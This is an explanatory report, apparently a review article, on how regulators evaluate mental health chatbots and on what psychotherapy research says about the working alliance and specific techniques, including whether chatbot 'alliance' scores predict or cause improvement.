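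| Duration of trial | Long enough for the disorder and treatment; 6 weeks for Rejoyn, 16 for Motivista | No single minimum | No single minimum |
| Follow-up | No single minimum; about 4 weeks for both apps | No single minimum; provisional listing usually lasts 12 months | A set period for gathering evidence after an early assessment |
| Monitoring | Makers must report certain adverse events and malfunctions | Makers report under device law; a 2024 law added measurement of use and results | Makers report to the MHRA and collect data on use and results |

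The FDA's approach is the best test of whether the therapeutic content works. Germany and NICE give more weight to whether patients and the health system benefit from the product in ordinary use. A health service considering a chatbot needs evidence of both, and a single six-week sham-controlled trial won't provide the second.

### The advisory committee of November 2025

On November 6, 2025, the FDA asked its Digital Health Advisory Committee, a panel of outside experts, how the agency should judge a hypothetical device from its briefing, a prescription chatbot built on a language model. In the FDA's scenario, a patient with major depression keeps refusing therapy but is willing to use the chatbot alone at home.

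FDA's *24 Hour Summary of the Digital Health Advisory Committee* (2025) records that committee members saw benefits in a prescribed chatbot, including shorter waits and better access in places with few therapists. They also worried that it would miss signs of self-harm, give dangerous advice or encourage overuse. They thought a clinician should examine the patient before prescribing the chatbot, partly to rule out a physical cause of the symptoms. They also thought the patient and clinician should agree in advance what to do if the symptoms get worse.

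Committee members wanted "robust comparators beyond wait-list controls", according to the approved minutes, FDA's *Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Meeting Brief Summary* (2025). The Peterson Health Technology Institute, which evaluates digital health products, reported that self-guided tools help untreated people with mild to moderate symptoms. The psychiatrist John Torous objected that many of the underlying studies had used waitlist or inactive controls. The institute's director, Caroline Pearson, agreed that the concern was valid and offered to share results separated by type of control.

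*FDA questions on genAI-enabled chatbots raise concerns from expert panel* (Craven, 2025) reports that Torous suggested several alternative comparisons: a medication, going for a walk, or a chatbot that talks about something other than health. Comparison with a medication would show whether patients lose anything by choosing the chatbot instead, and comparison with walking would show whether the chatbot beats something free. Comparison with the unrelated chatbot would show whether the therapeutic content matters.

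The committee also wanted trials to exclude as few people as possible and to measure daily functioning and how often the chatbot misses a safety problem, in addition to PHQ-9 scores. It recommended starting with close clinical supervision and loosening it in steps.

Click screened 1,205 people for the Motivista trial and enrolled fewer than half of them. The psychiatrist Wayne Goodman told the committee that a prescriber would need regular reports on how the patient was doing. That goes further than the FDA's precedents. Rejoyn, for example, does not monitor symptoms and cannot alert the prescriber.

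#### Over-the-counter, autonomous and pediatric use

The FDA then asked about the wider claims in its briefing and about use in younger patients. According to the FDA's minutes, the members considered all of these uses riskier than the original one.

| Proposed extension | What the committee would want |
|---|---|
| Over the counter, for people with a diagnosis | Mild depression only; results as good as with supervision; a reliable check of the diagnosis; long-term safety data |
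| Diagnosis and treatment without a clinician | Close agreement with clinicians' diagnoses; a proven way to rule out other illnesses; extensive randomized trials; a way to stop or refer the user when in doubt |
| The same, for several conditions "related to sadness" | The highest standard of all, with long-term research and tested methods for telling the conditions apart |
| Prescription use at 21 or younger | Large pediatric trials with specialists; designs for each stage of development; limits on use; continuous clinical oversight |

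For over-the-counter use, members wanted independent investigators to run high-quality trials "over a substantial duration of time". The neurologist Ray Dorsey asked for years of safety data from thousands of people, because hundreds of thousands might use the product.

If none of the *n* participants in a trial suffers a particular harm, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, the upper end of a 95% confidence interval. With 228 participants, the number in Motivista's safety analysis, that upper limit is 1.3%. A harm that affects one user in a hundred could go unseen in a trial of that size, yet it would affect 2,000 of 200,000 users. To rule out a rate above one in a thousand, researchers would need about 3,000 participants with no cases.

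The discussion of children was the most uneasy. Craven reports that Ami Bhatt, the chair, said the committee was "so concerned that we don't know what to say". Members recognized that many young people cannot get care, but strongly opposed over-the-counter or autonomous use for them.

The FDA has since accepted much less evidence on young adults for a different product, Motivista. Only four people aged 18 to 21 took part in its trial, and the agency let Click extrapolate from older patients because schizophrenia follows the same course at both ages. Motivista has fixed content, and its users remain under a clinician's care. The case for extrapolating would be much weaker for a chatbot that a 14-year-old uses alone, because the risks depend on how young people respond to the chatbot as well as on the illness.

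#### Objections from outside the committee

Speakers at the meeting disagreed about how strict the FDA should be. Nicholas Jacobson of Dartmouth, whose team developed the chatbot Therabot, warned against approving chatbots for one diagnosis at a time or only by prescription. Many patients have more than one disorder. Millions of people already use general-purpose chatbots that have had no review, and they may keep using them if a rule keeps a tested product off the market.

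Diana Zuckerman of the National Center for Health Research considered the 510(k) route inappropriate for these products and wanted randomized trials under either of the other routes. Michael Abrams of the consumer group Public Citizen argued that children should not use autonomous chatbots until trials show they are safe and effective in adults. Abrams also wanted the FDA to examine how a chatbot's behavior might drift before the product is sold, instead of leaving this to later monitoring.

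Jacobson is right that the alternative to an authorized chatbot is often ChatGPT rather than a therapist. That is a good reason to include a general-purpose chatbot as a comparison group in a trial. The trial is still needed because nobody yet knows whether the purpose-built product is better.

### What the FDA has done since

The FDA has not turned the committee's advice into requirements. On August 18, 2026, it published a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, which covers devices of every kind (FDA, 2026). Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, counts 26 questions in the paper, on matters from risk assessment to monitoring after sale. On its page for the paper, the FDA stresses that the document is neither draft nor final guidance.

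The paper proposes judging risk by what the software does and by what would happen if someone relied on a wrong answer. The first scale rises from software that only provides information to software that acts on its own. A chatbot that treats depression without a clinician would rank high on both scales, because it acts on its own and a wrong answer could lead to a death.

According to the law firm Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the FDA does not appear to plan a separate standard of evidence for generative AI. But the agency asks whether it could accept more uncertainty before a product is sold if the maker monitors it closely afterwards, the approach Abrams had warned against. Covington adds that the FDA does not specify how much evidence each level of risk would require, and that formal guidance could be years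 away.

More than 500 comments had arrived by the time RAPS, a society of regulatory professionals, published *GenAI*. *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), from the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business federation, supports the two scales but warns that badly calibrated rules could delay useful products and discourage investment.

The FDA's *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026* also includes planned guidance on clinical evidence for digital mental health treatment devices, a subject developers keep asking about. Moen (2026), in *Is AI therapy FDA-approved?*, a status page from a mental health app company, found it on a list of documents still "under construction", with no publication date.

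The FDA has started a pilot program called TEMPO, which covers digital devices for several chronic conditions, including depression and anxiety. Makers can ask the agency not to enforce some requirements, including review before sale, while they collect data from patients in clinician-supervised care. The program resembles Germany's provisional listing. It could produce useful evidence about ordinary use, but not proof of benefit unless makers include a control group.

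### Small effects and high costs

Public Citizen told the committee that the FDA had cleared digital devices on limited evidence. Small developers complain that they can't afford to produce the evidence the FDA already asks for. If both are right, FDA review is expensive for small developers and still lets weak treatments through.

Rejoyn partly supports the first complaint. Its maker paid for a large sham-controlled trial, which narrowly missed its main target, and the FDA still cleared the app. The FDA requires "reasonable assurance" of safety and effectiveness but has not set a minimum effect size for these apps. A small average benefit may be acceptable for a low-risk product that patients use alongside other treatment, but it is less acceptable for a stand-alone chatbot, which may replace a better treatment.

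Woebot's closure is the usual example of the second complaint. The company shut down its chatbot on June 30, 2025, after about 1.5 million people had used it. Its founder, Alison Darcy, told the news site STAT that the cost and difficulty of meeting the FDA's requirements were largely to blame. Darcy said the company wanted to use language models, but the agency had not yet worked out how to regulate them. This is her own account, and free general-purpose chatbots must also have made a scripted product harder to sell.

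Pear Therapeutics had three FDA-authorized products, including reSET, when it filed for bankruptcy in April 2023. A court-supervised auction of its assets raised only about $6 million. Its chief executive, Corey McCann, blamed insurers for refusing to pay. Pear had already passed the FDA's review, so a lower FDA standard would have saved it money but would not have given insurers a reason to pay.

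It might even have made them more reluctant. Bradley Karlin, of the US government's health research agency ARPA-H, told the committee that insurers want evidence from ordinary use as well as randomized trials. They worry that most people soon stop using digital tools. According to the FDA's minutes, insurers currently favor prescription products that the FDA has cleared and do not cover stand-alone conversational ones.

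The review takes less time than developers' complaints might suggest. The FDA's *510(k) Premarket Notification* database shows that the agency took 11 months to clear Rejoyn, and the FDA's entry for Motivista shows seven and a half months. Trials and sales cost far more than the paperwork. HLTH's *Click Therapeutics and Boehringer Ingelheim Secure Series D Funding* (2026) reports that the drug company Boehringer Ingelheim invested $50 million in Click as part of a deal to bring Motivista to market, but few small developers have such a partner.

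Several proposals at the November meeting would lower the cost of meeting the same standard of evidence. Jeffrey Cooper, who runs a small software company, asked for lower fees for small businesses and clearer requirements from the start. The psychologist Patricia Arean recommended funding in phases, with trials that test a chatbot under controlled and ordinary conditions at the same time. Clear requirements may help most, since a company that must guess which comparison group the FDA will accept risks paying for the wrong trial.

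## What is known about why psychotherapy works

A chatbot's maker can't build the kind of sham the FDA recommends without knowing which part of the product is therapeutic. Psychologists have argued about the same question in human therapy since 1936, when Saul Rosenzweig observed that very different therapies seemed to get similar results and suggested that they worked through something they had in common. He compared this to the race in *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland* after which the Dodo awards everyone a prize. Psychologists still call the claim that all therapies work equally well the "Dodo Bird Verdict".

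If Rosenzweig was right, a chatbot that responds warmly might relieve depression without teaching any particular technique. Otherwise, people could enjoy talking to it for months and remain depressed.

### The working alliance

The common factor that researchers have studied most is the working alliance. The usual definition comes from the psychologist Edward Bordin, who gave it three parts:

- **Bond:** patient and therapist trust and respect each other.
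- **Goals:** they agree on what the therapy should achieve.
- **Tasks:** they agree on what to do to get there.

A patient can have a good bond with the therapist and still not agree with them on the tasks of therapy. *The Alliance in Adult Psychotherapy* (Flückiger, Del Re and colleagues, 2018) includes part of a session with a man who has an anxiety disorder. He trusts the therapist's expertise but finds his thought diary silly. He turns out to be afraid of what an honest look at himself might bring up, and unsure whether to discuss the diary with his wife. The therapist takes up these worries and suggests going in steps.

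Researchers usually measure the alliance by asking patients how much they agree with statements such as "My therapist and I respect each other". Therapists or outside observers can also rate it. The studies that Flückiger and colleagues collected used 39 different measures, and even the best-established ones overlap by less than half. Two studies of "the alliance" may therefore have measured somewhat different things.

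### The contextual model

The most developed theory of common factors is the psychologist Bruce Wampold's contextual model. As *The Role of Common Factors in Psychotherapy Outcomes* (Cuijpers, Reijnders and Huibers, 2019) describes the model, the patient first has to trust the therapist enough to begin, and therapy then helps through three pathways.

One possible reason psychotherapy works is the real relationship, the personal connection between a patient and therapist who are genuine with each other. Contact with a caring person may help in itself, especially when the patient has few other good relationships. *Healing in a Social Context* (Wampold, 2021) cites evidence that the bond predicts outcomes best in patients with little social support.

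Psychotherapy also works through expectation. A therapist offers an explanation of the problem and a way to deal with it, and the patient becomes more hopeful. Expectation can have a strong effect on pain, too. In one experiment, a machine gave patients an opioid after surgery. They felt more relief when a physician told them they were getting a powerful painkiller than when they received the same dose without knowing it.

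The last pathway is health-promoting action. Patients start seeing friends again, for example, or learn to think about setbacks in a more helpful way. Most therapists would recognize these as techniques of particular therapies. In Wampold's contextual model, a technique such as challenging negative thoughts relieves depression by giving the patient a reason for hope and something healthy to do. Another credible technique could do the same, because the technique doesn't need to correct anything specific. The rival medical model holds that challenging negative thoughts works by correcting the thinking that keeps the patient depressed.

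Under Wampold's contextual model, therapy therefore still needs technique. A chatbot that only sympathizes offers a kind of relationship but no explanation and no tasks, so even this model predicts that it will help less than a complete therapy.

### How well the relationship predicts the outcome

Flückiger and colleagues combined 295 studies of face-to-face therapy with more than 30,000 patients. The correlation between alliance and outcome was 0.278, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation that one measure accounts for:

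0.278² ≈ 0.08

The alliance accounts for about 8% of the differences in how well patients do. If both measures follow bell curves, about 59% of patients with an above-average alliance have an above-average outcome, compared with 41% of the others. The link is modest but consistent. It appeared in every major type of therapy and regardless of who rated the alliance, and only 2% of the results were in the opposite direction.

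Researchers often convert this correlation into an effect size of about 0.58. That figure can't be compared with the smaller effect size of 0.3 for antidepressants over placebo, which comes from randomly assigned groups. The alliance figure compares treated patients who got on well with their therapist to treated patients who didn't.

For internet-based therapy, the same meta-analysis found almost the same correlation between alliance and outcome, 0.275, in 23 studies. Other meta-analyses have found somewhat lower correlations, down to about 0.20. According to Wampold, the patients in these studies were rating their alliance with a therapist they reached through the internet. The studies therefore show that the correlation holds when therapy is delivered remotely, but not whether it holds when a chatbot replaces the therapist.

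Empathy predicts outcome about as well as the alliance does. Elliott, Bohart and colleagues (2011) found a correlation of 0.31 between empathy and outcome in 59 samples with 3,599 clients. Client and observer ratings of empathy predicted outcome better than measures of how accurately therapists understood their clients, so whether the client feels understood seems to matter most.

Therapists also differ in their results. Wampold describes a large depression trial in which neither patients nor psychiatrists knew who was taking the drug and who was taking the placebo. Whether patients took the drug or the placebo accounted for about 3% of the variation in outcomes, and which psychiatrist they saw accounted for about 9%. Among psychotherapists, neither experience nor school of therapy predicts who gets better results. How warmly and persuasively they respond to videos of difficult patients is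 a better predictor. Trainees who did this well at the start of their training had better results two to five years later.

Wampold reports that therapists who form good alliances with many different patients get better results than therapists who don't. This helps answer the objection that the alliance predicts outcome only because easygoing patients both like their therapists and recover quickly, since a few easygoing patients can't explain a difference between therapists. However, the therapists who form good alliances may also be better at teaching techniques, which could contribute to their better results.

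### Why a correlation is not enough

*Artificial intelligence-based psychotherapy* (2025) states that it is "now widely accepted" that common factors contribute significantly to the success of therapy. Cuijpers and colleagues think the evidence is much weaker than this suggests. A good alliance between therapist and patient, one of the common factors, may relieve symptoms, but relief may also improve the alliance, and something else, such as motivation, may improve both.

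They set out five requirements that a factor has to meet before anyone can call it a cause of recovery. Applied to the alliance, they are:

1. **Timing.** The alliance improves before the symptoms do.
2. **Dose and response.** A larger improvement in the alliance brings a larger improvement in symptoms.
3. **No third variable.** Nothing else explains both changes.
4. **Experiment.** When researchers deliberately strengthen the alliance, patients do better.
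5. **Theory.** There is a convincing account of how the alliance produces the change.

As of 2019, no common factor or specific ingredient met all five criteria. Hundreds of trials had shown that psychotherapy works, but research on how it works had been, in the reviewers' words, "in the pilot phase of research for five decades".

#### Which comes first

The timing requirement guards against reverse causation. Suppose a woman's depression begins to lift in the third week of therapy because the episode is ending on its own. She credits her therapist, rates the alliance highly and is well by the end of therapy. A researcher who compares her alliance in week 3 with her symptoms in week 12 will find that a good alliance came before a good outcome, although the alliance did not cause her improvement.

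*The reciprocal relationship between alliance and early treatment symptoms* (Flückiger, Rubel and colleagues, 2020) tested whether patients who rated the alliance higher than usual after one session had milder symptoms than usual at the start of the next. It used data from 17 studies and 5,350 patients over the first seven sessions. The analysis compared each patient's scores with their own usual levels, which removes stable differences between people, such as how trusting they are. It also adjusted for how bad the symptoms had been at the earlier session.

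A better alliance predicted milder symptoms at the next session (coefficient −0.065), and worse symptoms at the start of a session predicted a poorer alliance at the end of it (−0.148). Both coefficients are in standard deviations of the patient's own scores. If someone's depression score typically varies by 3 points around its average, a session with an alliance one standard deviation better than usual predicts a score about 0.2 points lower a week later.

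The second coefficient is larger, but its two ratings are about 50 minutes apart, compared with a week for the first, and effects usually fade with time. The larger coefficient therefore doesn't prove that symptoms affect the alliance more than the alliance affects symptoms. In a press release on the news service idw, Christoph Flückiger describes the result as a "positive upward spiral", in which a good relationship reduces symptoms and the relief strengthens the relationship.

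The study is the best evidence that the alliance meets the timing requirement, although the effect is small. A third variable that changes from week to week could still explain the link. For example, a patient who becomes more optimistic might rate both the therapist and the symptoms more favorably, particularly since patients fill in both questionnaires. The link between alliance and later symptoms was also weaker in patients with more severe symptoms. If the same is true of chatbots, a friendly one will be less helpful to people with severe symptoms, who most need treatment.

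#### Experiments with warmth

The best experiments on the relationship between therapist and patient come from outside psychotherapy. Wampold describes a trial for irritable bowel syndrome that used sham acupuncture, with a device that only seems to pierce the skin. One group received only their usual care. Another received the sham treatment from a businesslike acupuncturist who said little. The third received the same sham treatment after a warm conversation of about 45 minutes, in which the acupuncturist asked about their illness but gave no advice.

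| Group | Patients reporting moderate or substantial improvement |
|---|---|
| Usual care | 3% |
| Sham with little conversation | 20% |
| Sham with a warm conversation | 37% |

Since the needles did nothing, the conversation must have caused most of the difference between the last two groups. The trial lasted only three weeks, though, and the patients judged their own improvement. Another experiment avoided self-report by measuring the itchy bump that forms when volunteers are pricked with histamine. After treatment with a fake cream, the bump shrank fastest when the physician was both warm and competent.

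The effects are smaller in ordinary medicine. A meta-analysis of randomized trials of ways to improve the relationship between clinician and patient found an average effect of 0.11 on health.

Researchers can't repeat the acupuncture trial with psychotherapy. An ethics board would not let them assign depressed patients to a deliberately cold therapist, and therapy without any relationship would no longer be therapy. Cuijpers and colleagues suggest a milder version, in which some therapists work to strengthen the alliance while others keep it steady.

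McAleavey and Castonguay (2015) suggest that the division between common and unique factors may be a "false dichotomy" in face-to-face therapy, because neither can exist without the other. A chatbot's developer can separate them further than a therapist can. For example, the developer could randomly assign users to two versions with the same exercises that differ only in how warmly the chatbot talks about them. An ethics board would still have to consider what the colder version might do to someone in distress.

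### Comparing one therapy with another

Researchers can also test the Dodo Bird Verdict directly by randomly assigning patients to different therapies. Cuijpers and colleagues collected meta-analyses of such trials that each included at least ten comparisons. In this selection, a positive d favors the therapy named first.

| Disorder | Comparison | d | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depression | Nondirective supportive therapy vs. other therapies | −0.20 | −0.32 to −0.08 |
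| Depression | Cognitive behavioral vs. supportive therapy | 0.10 | −0.06 to 0.25 |
| Psychotic disorders | Befriending vs. other therapies | −0.37 | −0.60 to −0.13 |
| Eating disorders | Cognitive behavioral vs. other therapies | 0.31 | 0.16 to 0.46 |
| Post-traumatic stress disorder | Trauma-focused cognitive behavioral vs. other therapies | 0.48 | 0.14 to 0.83 |

Nondirective supportive therapy is the closest human equivalent of a warm chatbot that uses no specific therapeutic techniques. The therapist listens, encourages and helps patients express their feelings, but teaches no skills. In depression it did slightly worse than other therapies, by 0.20, which is just under the reviewers' rough threshold of 0.24 for a difference that matters to patients. The difference between cognitive behavioral and supportive therapy was not statistically significant, but its confidence interval includes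 0.20, so the two results don't conflict.

The gaps are wider for other disorders. For psychosis, befriending, in which someone provides friendly company, did clearly worse than other treatments. For post-traumatic stress disorder, therapies that deal directly with the trauma did better. If chatbots follow the same pattern, a health service could learn little about using a product for trauma from a trial in which friendly conversation relieved mild depression.

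Defenders of the common factors model reply that many of these comparisons were unfair. Some researchers tested their favorite therapy against one they had designed to fail, which lacked a credible rationale or properly trained therapists. In one set of depression trials, cognitive therapy lost its advantage once analysts counted only comparisons with genuine therapies. But unfair comparisons can't explain every difference between therapies. Eye movement desensitization and reprocessing, in which patients recall a trauma while making guided eye movements, outperformed cognitive behavioral therapy by 0.43 in treating post-traumatic stress disorder, and both are genuine therapies.

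Researchers' beliefs also affect the results. A review of 29 meta-analyses found a correlation of 0.26 between researchers' allegiance to a therapy and how well it did in their trials. That corresponds to an effect size of about 0.54, larger than any difference in the table. Nobody knows exactly why this happens. Therapists delivering the favored therapy may get better training and supervision, or the trial may have weaknesses that happen to favor that therapy. Developers run many of the trials of their own chatbots, so those trials probably have the same problem.

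Small differences in outcome between therapies don't prove that common factors cause the improvement. The average trial of cognitive behavioral therapy against another therapy for depression had 52 patients, far too few to detect a difference of 0.2. Two therapies can also produce the same result in different ways. One might teach a patient to question gloomy thoughts, so that he feels able to see friends again, while another might help a patient repair a marriage, which makes the gloomy thoughts fade.

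People who emphasize the therapeutic relationship often cite a 1992 pie chart that credits 30% of patients' improvement to common factors and 15% to specific techniques. Cuijpers and colleagues point out that these numbers were rough impressions from the literature. A later meta-analysis of supportive counseling for depression tried to calculate the shares and got about 50% for common factors, 17% for specific ones and 33% for influences outside therapy. Most of its trials were of poor quality, and researchers' allegiance to a therapy strongly affected the results, so the reviewers warn against relying on these percentages too. Citing either set of percentages in sales material does not show how a company's chatbot works.

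### Taking a therapy apart

Component studies test technique more directly. Researchers compare a therapy with a version that has one part removed or added. If the part matters, patients who get it should do better.

Ahn and Wampold (2001), in *Where Oh Where Are the Specific Ingredients?*, combined 27 studies that compared a therapy with and without its supposedly critical part, and found no significant difference in outcomes. They concluded that the specific ingredients were not responsible for the benefits.

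Later reviews had more mixed results. According to Cuijpers and colleagues, a review of 66 studies again found that removing part of a therapy made no significant difference, but adding a part brought a small benefit. A meta-analysis of 16 depression studies found that full treatments worked better than reduced ones, with an effect size of 0.21. In three of those studies, patients did better when therapists combined cognitive work with behavioral activation (helping people resume rewarding activities).

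The early null result now looks less convincing. All but one of the studies in the depression meta-analysis had less than a fifth of the participants needed to detect the effect of a single part of a therapy. The exception, which added emotion regulation training to cognitive behavioral therapy, found a benefit. Pooling many small studies solves only some of the problem because each tested a different part, so the average could hide the effects of a few essential parts among many useless ones.

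Evidence that a part of therapy helps doesn't show how it helps. In a meta-analysis of 26 studies of cognitive behavioral therapy, negative thinking and depression improved together. But on most measures, negative thinking improved about as much with other therapies and with antidepressants. All these treatments may work by changing negative thoughts, or the thoughts may be a symptom that fades with the rest. Another review covered 35 studies that formally tested whether a treatment works by changing some intermediate variable (mediation). About half found no mediation for the variable they examined.

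Specific ingredients are therefore no better established as causes than the alliance is.

### What each view predicts for a chatbot

The two views lead to different predictions about chatbots, which researchers could test with randomized trials.

| Comparison | If common factors do most of the work | If specific ingredients do |
|---|---|---|
| Warm conversation without technique vs. structured therapy | Nearly equal | Structured therapy clearly better |
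| Full program vs. an equally credible one without its main technique | About equal | Full program better |
| The same exercises in a warm vs. a neutral tone | Warm version better | Little difference |

The contextual model predicts a small gap between warm conversation and structured therapy. Trials with human therapists also suggest a small gap for depression, with an effect size of perhaps 0.1 to 0.2. A much larger gap in chatbot trials would be good evidence that technique matters more with a chatbot than it seems to with a therapist.

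It could also mean that chatbots don't supply the common factors. The real relationship requires two people who are genuine with each other, and users' ability to rate a chatbot on an alliance questionnaire doesn't show that the chatbot meets this condition. Warm conversation might then fail with a chatbot even though it works with a therapist.

Many cognitive behavioral therapists hold a view between these two. According to Wampold, they see the alliance as a collaboration that patients need in order to do the hard work of therapy. On this view, warmth helps by keeping people doing the exercises, and a warm chatbot without exercises should achieve little. Researchers could check this by recording how many exercises people complete with a warm and a neutral version of a chatbot. If the warm version's advantage comes mostly from extra practice, the exercises are producing the benefit.

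The dispute also affects how to read a failed trial. Suppose a company compares its therapy chatbot with a friendly chatbot that teaches nothing, and users of both improve equally. If common factors drive recovery, the friendly chatbot was a treatment too, and both products may work. Otherwise, both groups may have recovered on their own. The company can tell which happened only if the trial also includes a group that uses neither chatbot.

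## Whether a chatbot helps through something like an alliance

Makers of mental health chatbots often report that users form a working alliance with the software, with scores close to those of psychotherapy patients. These scores show that users feel they have an alliance. There is less evidence that users with a stronger alliance improve more, and even less that the alliance causes the improvement.

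### Questionnaires written for therapists

The usual measure of alliance is the Working Alliance Inventory. Its short form has 12 statements about bond, goals and tasks, and gives an average score from 1 to 5. Researchers generally adapt it for a chatbot by changing one word. In *Engagement, Feasibility, and Perceived Alliance*, Schäfer, Krause and Köhler (2026) replaced "therapist" with "Clare", the chatbot they studied at the Charité hospital in Berlin. They counted 3.45 or more as a high alliance, a threshold other researchers had proposed for human therapy. They also used the Mobile Agnew Relationship Measure, in which users of health apps rate 25 statements from 1 to 7. A score of 5 or more indicates a strong alliance.

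Van Swearingen, Hull and colleagues (2026), in *Functional outcomes and naturalistic engagement with a purpose-built conversational AI*, asked users of the chatbot Ash how often they felt that "Ash and I are working towards mutually agreed upon goals". This statement can mean something different when it names a chatbot instead of a therapist. A therapist who agrees to a goal has thought about it and could have objected. Ash has no goals of its own for the user, so it doesn't agree to goals in this sense. A user who answers "always" may mean that the chatbot asked what they wanted and kept to it, or only that they like the app.

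Statements about being known or understood have a similar problem. A language model retains nothing between conversations unless the product stores earlier messages and feeds them back in, and users can't easily tell whether it does. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports a month-long experiment with 2,028 British adults, in which only some participants had a chatbot with access to their earlier chats. Even without that access, participants rated warmer chatbots as more personalized, by 13 points on a 100-point scale. People may think a friendly chatbot remembers them when it doesn't.

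Alliance scores may also measure satisfaction. *User Experience and Early Clinical Outcomes of a Mental Wellness Chatbot* (Graupensperger, Ward and colleagues, 2026), a pilot study of a chatbot from the company Spring Health, found a correlation of 0.81 between alliance and how acceptable users found the product. The two measures therefore share about two-thirds of their variation (0.81 squared). *Does the Digital Therapeutic Alliance Exist?*, a review of 28 studies, makes user engagement part of the concept of alliance. Researchers who define alliance that way can't present a link between alliance and engagement as a discovery.

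### What users report

People claimed that users bond with software before language models existed. In 2021 Alison Darcy, Woebot's founder, and four colleagues published a study of Woebot users with "evidence of human-level bonds" in its title. People can evidently report a bond with a program that follows a script. According to *Exploring Real-World Use of AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support*, participants in a later four-week diary study of Woebot and a similar app, Wysa, described a weaker "light bond".

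Users of Therabot, a Dartmouth chatbot that runs on a language model, gave it an average alliance score of 3.59 on a five-point scale. *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment* (Heinz, Mackin and colleagues, 2025) calls this comparable to outpatient psychotherapy. The standard deviation was 1.27, which is large for that scale. If the scores roughly follow a bell curve, about a third of users rated the alliance below the midpoint of 3.

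The comparison with outpatients is also between two different populations. Therabot's participants had volunteered to try an AI, and The Mental Elf's *GenAI chatbots can treat clinical level mental health symptoms*, a commentary on the trial, notes that they may have been younger and more comfortable with technology than most patients. People probably compare a therapist with others they have confided in, and a chatbot with other software, so two groups can give the same score to quite different relationships.

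*Generative AI Purpose-built for Social and Mental Health* (Hull, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reported a higher alliance score for the chatbot Ash. The study followed 299 adults with at least moderate depression or anxiety, and the average score was 3.96 in week 6, when 72% of them were still using Ash.

The Charité study of Clare gives a better idea of how few people may keep using a chatbot. Users talk to Clare by phone and text, and it uses a language model and exercises from cognitive behavioral therapy. Schäfer and colleagues recruited adults through online advertisements between November 2023 and April 2024. Of the 527 who completed the first survey, 348 actively used the chatbot. At four weeks, only 53 of those 348 (15%) met the study's criteria for continued use and completed questionnaires. At eight weeks, 21 (6%) did.

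| Chatbot | Who rated it | Average alliance (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Therabot | Participants in the trial | 3.59 |
| Ash | Users with at least moderate symptoms | 3.96 in week 6 |
| Clare | The 53 users who stayed four weeks | 3.20 in the first week, 3.40 in week 4 |
| Clare | The 21 users who stayed eight weeks | 2.91 in the first week, 3.34 in week 8 |

In an earlier report on the same group of Clare users, the average alliance score was 3.76. The people who stayed had therefore started with a weaker alliance than users in general, so a strong early alliance does not seem to have kept people using Clare.

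Among those who stayed four weeks, stress fell by 1.1 points on a 20-point scale and social anxiety by 1.7 points on a 12-point scale. Life satisfaction rose by 6.2 points on a scale from 5 to 35, a large change for a month. A short measure of depression and anxiety improved by 0.7 points, which could be due to chance, and loneliness got slightly worse. Among the 21 who stayed eight weeks, more than half of the gain in life satisfaction had disappeared by then. The study can't establish that Clare caused these improvements, because it had no control group and the more distressed users were more likely to leave.

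### Whether the alliance predicts improvement

Hull and colleagues provide the best evidence that alliance with a chatbot predicts improvement. Users' alliance with the chatbot Ash in week 2 accounted for 9% of the variation in depression outcomes in week 6 and 11% for anxiety, equivalent to correlations of about 0.30 and 0.33. The correlation for human therapy is similar, at 0.28. But Slingshot AI, which makes Ash, collected the data, and some users may have already felt better by week 2 and rated the chatbot more highly because of it.

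The Clare study found correlations of 0.20 or less between alliance and symptoms. With 53 people, an observed correlation of 0.20 is compatible with a true value from about −0.07 to 0.45, so the study can neither confirm nor rule out a link as strong as the one found in human therapy.

Graupensperger and colleagues asked 125 adults for their first impressions of the Spring Health chatbot and measured their symptoms two weeks later. Those who felt that it understood their concerns improved more (a correlation of 0.22), as did those who found its replies personalized (0.29). Feeling heard and validated had no clear link with improvement, though it was the experience most closely tied to alliance scores a week into the study. A developer who trained a chatbot to raise its alliance scores might therefore make users feel more heard without improving their symptoms.

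Posts on Reddit also suggest that practical agreement matters more than the bond. *Like a Therapist, But Not* (2026) measured how strongly each part of the alliance was associated with a positive attitude to AI support, on a scale from 0 to 1. The association was 0.93 for agreement on tasks, 0.79 for goals and only 0.12 for the bond. But a favorable post doesn't mean that the person recovered. The alliance ratings and the attitudes also came from the same posts, and someone who writes that a chatbot's exercises suited them will naturally sound pleased.

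Heavy use is a poor measure of the alliance. Ash users who sent more messages reported a stronger alliance but no better sleep or life satisfaction, whereas Clare users who sent more reported a weaker alliance. In a Mexican app trial described by the economist Manuela Angelucci, the benefits outlasted the period of heavy use.

### Mediation in numbers

Researchers often use mediation analysis to test whether the alliance causes improvement or only predicts it. The analysis splits a treatment's effect into the part that passes through an intermediate variable, here the alliance, and the part that doesn't. Suppose a trial compares a therapy chatbot with a general-purpose one, and all participants rate their alliance with their chatbot. After eight weeks, the average PHQ-9 score is 2 points lower in the therapy chatbot group.

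- Path a is the therapy chatbot's effect on the alliance. Its users rate the alliance 0.5 points higher on average.
- Path b is the link between alliance and symptoms among people using the same chatbot. Each extra point of alliance goes with a PHQ-9 score 1.2 points lower.

The indirect effect is the product of the two:

ab = 0.5 × (−1.2) = −0.6

The alliance appears to account for 0.6 points of the 2-point benefit, or 30%. The other 1.4 points came about in some other way.

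Random assignment makes the two groups similar at the start, which protects the estimate of the chatbot's effect on alliance (path a) from confounding. The estimate of alliance's effect on outcomes (path b) can still be confounded, because nobody assigned participants to a strong or a weak alliance.

Now suppose that the alliance has no effect on symptoms at all, but hopefulness affects both. Participants who are one standard deviation more hopeful than average rate the alliance 0.6 points higher and finish 2 points lower on the PHQ-9, whichever chatbot they use. If alliance scores have a standard deviation of 1 point, participants who rate the alliance one point above their group's average will typically be 0.6 standard deviations more hopeful. Their hopefulness alone lowers their PHQ-9 score by

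0.6 × 2 = 1.2 points

This is all of path b. The researchers would report that the alliance explains 30% of the benefit when it actually explains none. If PHQ-9 scores have a standard deviation of 5, the same numbers produce a correlation of −0.24 between alliance and symptoms, about as strong as the link in human therapy. A larger trial would not remove the false effect, only estimate it more precisely.

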